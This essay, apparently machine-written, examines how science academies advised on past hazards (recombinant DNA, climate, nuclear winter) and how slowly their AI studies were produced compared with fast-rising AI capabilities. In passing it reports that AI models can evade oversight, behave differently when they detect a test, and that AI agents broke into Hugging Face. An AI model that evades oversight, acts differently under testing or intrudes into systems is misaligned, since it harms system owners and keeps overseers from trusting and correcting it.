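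**Recombinant DNA.** In 1973, scientists who had learned to join DNA from different species asked the academy to look into the dangers. A committee under the biochemist Paul Berg replied in July 1974 with a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter also asked for government guidelines and an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in 1975.

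Berg's committee admitted that it was judging potential risk with few experimental data. Its experimental evidence was no better than the evidence on loss of control in 2026, and arguably worse. But it could name the experiments that worried it, and it knew that some of the ingredients were dangerous on their own. Its members also included inventors of the technique, who could stop their own work and persuade colleagues to do the same, and the government paid for much of the research. An academy that asked for a pause in AI would mostly be addressing companies whose work it doesn't fund and whose researchers it doesn't employ.

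In 1979, the White House science office asked the academy whether rising carbon dioxide would warm the climate. A small group under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days and published *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

Most of the warming projected in the 1979 Charney report was still decades away. But scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide since 1958, they understood how the gas traps heat, and two research groups had built climate models that Charney's panel could compare. AI researchers can measure trends in capability, but they have no comparable theory for estimating the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and no one has a formula for converting that trend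 into a probability of losing control.

**Nuclear winter.** The Defense Department asked the academy whether smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool the Earth. *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, but stressed that the uncertainties were very large.

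This is the closest of the three to loss of control, because it had never happened and nobody could test it. The committee broke the problem into steps: how much would burn, how much smoke that would produce, how high the smoke would rise, how long it would stay there, and how much sunlight it would block. Scientists could study parts of these steps in ordinary fires and volcanic eruptions, and the committee could then estimate a range for the overall effect.

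A committee on AI could apply the same method to the three conditions that the panels describe. In 2017 it would have had very little evidence to use at each step. By 2025 it could have used experiments on deception, copying code and recognising tests, though not to calculate anything as definite as a drop in temperature. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that Charney and the nuclear winter committee did not have.

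In each of these cases, the academy had a fairly precise account of how the harm might happen, with parts that scientists could check, and it did not wait for proof of harm. No such account existed for AI when the first academy reports came out, but there has been a rough one since about 2024.

### Was the restraint right?

The best argument for restraint is that early advice would probably have been bad. In 2018, the most impressive AI systems played board games, so an academy committee on loss of control might have recommended rules for systems that learn by playing against themselves. Language models would have made much of this irrelevant within a few years, but the rules might have stayed in place. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger as part of an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early can get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people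 unprotected.

The academies also did reasonably well when they had something to measure. The biology committee's overall conclusion has held up better than many stronger claims in either direction. Even the United Nations panel, with its much broader mandate, wrote in July 2026 that how much AI could help private groups make biological weapons was poorly understood, so a firm answer from an academy years earlier would have been a guess.

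The best argument on the other side is that governments need advice most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Ms Okafor is a technology minister in the autumn of 2026. She has read about Hugging Face, and her officials suggest three measures:

- Companies would have to keep AI agents off the internet while they test them for hacking.
- They would have to report any escape within 24 hours.
- They would need permission before giving an agent control of a power grid.

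She can read in the panels' publications that models can evade oversight and that aviation and medicine rely on incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. The panels will not tell her which of the three measures to adopt, but a consensus study could recommend one and name the agency that should enforce it.

The study would not need to settle whether AI might end humanity, because a rule on reporting escapes would take little effort to follow and would be useful even if every escape were minor. Berg's committee took a similar approach when it asked for a delay that scientists could later lift.

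The academies' restraint was mostly sound until about 2022 but is much harder to defend after that. In 2023 the UK academies said the longer-term concerns about existential risk were important, and in 2024 the G7 academies wrote that formal safety guarantees would be required as the risks to human control grew. They should not have signed unless they believed this. If they did believe it, they should have explained to governments how the danger might arise and what a guarantee would consist of, and even a two-day workshop would have been a start.

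Pressure on the academies has since increased. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026), mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" in September about the pace of AI development. A declaration of emergency would get Ms Okafor's attention, but she would still have to choose between the three measures without an academy's advice.

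## How long academy studies take, measured against AI progress

Study time, the time from the request for a report to its publication, has ranged from two months to nearly four years in the academies' work on AI. The longest study was the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a consensus study of how AI affects jobs.

### Study times

| Document | Request | At work by | Release | Study time |
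|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society on machine learning | None; own initiative | November 2015 | 25 April 2017 | 17 months |
| National Academies on human-AI teams | Not found | May 2021 | 2022; month not found | 9 months planned |
| Australian academies on generative AI | February 2023 | Not found | Delivered March 2023, publicised 1 June | Under 9 weeks to delivery |
| SAPEA on AI in science | July 2023 | October 2023 | 15 April 2024 | 9 months |
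| National Academies on the future of work | 1 January 2021 | 6 July 2022 | 21 November 2024 | Nearly 47 months |
| National Academies on AI and biology | October 2023 | 21 June 2024 | 14 March 2025 | 16 to 17 months |
| National Academies on safety-critical systems | Not found | 11 July 2024 | 22 October 2025 | At least 15 months |
| Bliss and colleagues on cybersecurity | Not found | Not found | 24 June 2026 | Unknown |

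The future of work report has 2025 on its title page, but the National Academies released it at a webinar in November 2024.

A consensus study does not have to take years. The study of human-AI teams was scheduled to take about as long as SAPEA's rapid review took. The Royal Society took 17 months even though it had no sponsor to negotiate with.

The evidence in a report also predates its release. The National Academies say their study on safety-critical systems reflects what was known at the end of 2024, almost ten months before it came out.

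### Four years on the future of work

Congress requested the study of AI and jobs in a defence authorisation act, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) dates to 1 January 2021. According to *National Academies Artificial Intelligence Impact Study on Workforce*, a summary on the website GreaterWrong, the law set a two-year deadline and asked for findings and recommendations. The National Academies wrote in the statement of task that the report "will not provide recommendations". If the summary is accurate, this fell short of what Congress requested, and the report was almost 23 months late.

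The committee spent less than a third of the 47 months holding the meetings listed on its project page:

- About 18 months passed before the first listed meeting, on 6 July 2022. The page calls it meeting 2, so the committee had met at least once by then.
- The committee met for another 15 months, until 13 October 2023, when it was still working on the draft.
- The release came 13 months later, after outside review. One of the three staff members stopped working on the study at the end of 2023, which may have slowed it down.

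The nine listed meetings add up to about 23 scheduled hours, so scheduled discussion clearly took up very little of the four years. Committee members are volunteers with other jobs, and they do much of their work between meetings.

Eleven outside experts briefed the committee, according to a National Academies appendix. Nine spoke before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the other two spoke about a week after.

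Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-chaired the committee with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Mitchell said in *AI and the Future of Work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell* (Smith, 2024) that he had expected physical robots, such as driverless vehicles, to be among the kinds of AI that would affect jobs most. The committee "had to go back to square one" when ChatGPT and similar models appeared.

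The committee then turned to language models, which affect office work more than manual work. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, its members met in person to discuss ideas for the final report. The National Academies describe the report as a "reconceptualization" of their 2017 study of the same subject.

The delay did some good. If the committee had met a January 2023 deadline, it would have reported about a month after ChatGPT came out, and the report would probably have said far too much about robots and too little about chatbots.

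But the report was still out of date when it appeared. In the technical chapter, the National Academies call GPT-4 one of the most capable language models "as of July 2023", 16 months before the report's release. They describe Google's Gemini model as still in development in one passage and as already existing in others, probably because the committee updated only part of the text.

### What the committee found about jobs

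The committee compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, technologies that changed most of the economy. It cited estimates that AI could double US productivity growth, from about 1.4% a year to 3% or more, in the coming decade. At 1.4% a year, the same amount of work produces 15% more after ten years. At 3%, it produces 34% more. (In the Summary, the committee gives almost the same figures for growth in GDP, which looks like a slip.)

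The National Academies warned that most workers might not share in these gains, since wages had grown more slowly than productivity for 20 to 30 years. The committee described three possible futures:

- AI takes over more skilled tasks, which displaces workers in the middle and raises demand for top experts.
- AI outperforms people at nearly everything, and human labour loses much of its value.
- AI helps people with less training do work that now requires an expert. For example, nurses might diagnose more illnesses themselves.

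The committee considered the second unlikely in the near future and the third more speculative than the others, but gave no probabilities. It also declined to forecast total employment, citing a well-known academic study that had wrongly predicted software would eliminate jobs in accounting, bookkeeping and payroll. US employment in these services instead doubled, from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024.

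The committee could not make recommendations, so it listed 28 "opportunities" instead. One was to support research on AI safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Another was to plan for a wide range of scenarios, including "radical improvements" in AI.

Brynjolfsson said in the Stanford interview that the work had made clear there were real risks, "even catastrophic risk". The report has little on these risks because its task was to study the economy. Only one of its 11 findings covers risks such as those to safety and national security, and it deals mainly with how the response to them might change how quickly AI affects jobs.

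The committee's most useful idea for a fast-moving subject was to measure changes as they happen instead of predicting them. Payroll companies have data on what employers are paying this month, and recruitment websites have data on which skills employers want. The committee suggested that government and companies share such data and publish summaries for workers, while protecting privacy and business secrets.

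### How fast AI changes during a study

The best-known measure of AI progress over time comes from METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. A model's 50% **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

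METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. The average doubling time since 2019 is closer to seven months, but METR's table implied a doubling every 89 days from 2024 on. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at just over four months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time.

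If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a study that takes *L* months:

| Study time | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
| 47 months | 105 times | 3,400 times |

The last figure is only an illustration, because nobody has observed a four-month doubling time lasting 47 months. The seven-month column is the better guide for the future-of-work study, which ended in 2024.

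METR's measure has several limits:

- METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the measure can no longer show exactly how capable the best models are.
- In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. This matters little for the trend, since at a four-month doubling it is equivalent to about five weeks of progress.
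- The tasks have clear goals that METR can score. Much real work does not.
- Succeeding half the time is not enough for most jobs.

Bengio and colleagues, using a stricter standard than METR, wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. These task lengths are much shorter than METR's, but they grew at a similar rate, since tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months.

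### Why a report is not wrong by the same factor

A claim that AI cannot do something becomes false once a model can do it. Suppose a committee finishes a draft that says no AI agent can do a 40-hour job even half the time. The best agent can do five-hour jobs half the time, so this length, its time horizon, must double three times to reach 40 hours. The claim will stay true for 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but for only 12 if it doubles every four. If the committee publishes 18 months after finishing the draft, the claim will remain true for another three months at the slower rate, but will already have been false for six months at the faster one.

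Many claims depend on something other than the length of tasks AI can complete. A sixfold increase in that time horizon does not make laboratory cells grow six times faster or lead a hospital to replace its computers. This is one reason the biology committee's main conclusion held up better than some of its remarks about the tools.

**Statements about what models cannot do become outdated fastest.** The future of work committee wrote that getting language models to use other software correctly had proved "a surprisingly hard technical problem". By 2026 AI agents routinely ran programs, searched the web and operated other software, and some had used these abilities to break into Hugging Face.

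Engineering principles stay useful much longer. The committee on safety-critical systems wanted engineers to test a whole system, not just the model inside it. This advice holds for a driverless bus whether its pedestrian detector makes one error in 1,000 or one in a million, because a bus with an excellent detector can still have bad brakes.

Institutional advice also tends to stay relevant. For example, the suggestion that governments and companies share data on jobs does not depend on which AI model is best. If anything, sharing this data becomes more useful as AI improves, because official surveys take time.

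Forecasts can also overestimate progress. Mitchell acknowledged that the 2017 study, which he and Brynjolfsson had also co-chaired, was too optimistic about self-driving cars and did not foresee that people would be having intelligent conversations with computers by 2024. A committee therefore cannot keep its report current for longer by assuming that all AI will improve faster than expected.

A committee can date every claim about capabilities, as the future of work committee did with GPT-4, and say what would change its conclusions, as the biology committee did. A reader in 2026 can then tell which claims to check again.

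### Faster formats

Rapid expert consultations go through the National Academies' review, but they don't carry the institution's backing and can't recommend policy. Their evidence is more recent, but events can still make the text out of date within weeks, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. This can happen to anything written about frontier AI, however quickly it is produced.

Short national reports can still go through a fair amount of review. The Australian academies managed this in 2023 by answering narrow questions without making recommendations, but they had little time to investigate disagreements between experts. After the academies delivered the report, the public may have waited longer to see it than the academies took to write it.

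Annual reports are not necessarily quick to produce. Planning for the second *International AI Safety Report* began in February 2025 and the report appeared a year later, which is longer than SAPEA took. The advantage is that a new edition replaces the old one every year. The National Academies' study of technology and jobs was out by mid-April 2017 (Douglas, 2017, *NAS Releases Information Technology and The U.S. Workforce Report*), but its update took more than seven and a half years to appear.

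Interim updates can fill the gaps between annual reports. The United Nations panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about ten weeks after it happened, while governments were still deciding how to respond. Publishing this quickly leaves less time for outside review, and the panel still cannot recommend policy.

A standing committee on AI would serve for several years and write a series of reports. It could still have its reports reviewed by outsiders and make recommendations, but avoid much of the delay before a study's first meeting. That delay was up to 18 months for the future of work study and about eight months for the biology study, measured from the president's order to the first dated session.

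The academy would have less freedom to choose the right people for each question. A committee that could assess cyberattacks in March might know too little about viruses in September, so it would need to bring in temporary members and check their conflicts of interest. A sponsor would also have to pay before knowing what the committee would study, which is hard to arrange when federal agencies are cancelling contracts. The National Academies already have a permanent board on computing. Its staff supported the future of work study, but a separate committee wrote the report.

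A standing committee that completes each consensus study in about nine months would probably be the best compromise for most AI policy questions. It would be too slow for an emergency, when a rapid consultation or an interim update would be more useful.

### In defence of slow studies

The committee on the future of work included Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Laura Tyson, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. Politicians from either party would find it hard to dismiss a report that Strain and Tyson had both approved, and a law based on such agreement has a better chance of surviving the next election. Three authors working for a few weeks could not easily get that agreement.

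Outside review also takes time. Nine experts reviewed the draft and two more oversaw the process. Four of the 11 had briefed the committee in 2022, but they could still catch mistakes its members had missed. An error in a consensus study can do lasting damage because officials may cite the study for years.

A slow committee is also less likely to overreact to the latest product. The future of work committee met for almost a year after ChatGPT's release, which gave it time to decide what had changed. Its warning that timetables were uncertain was more sensible than many of the confident predictions from early 2023.

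These reasons justify taking time over discussion and review, but not spending up to 18 months on arrangements before a committee starts work.
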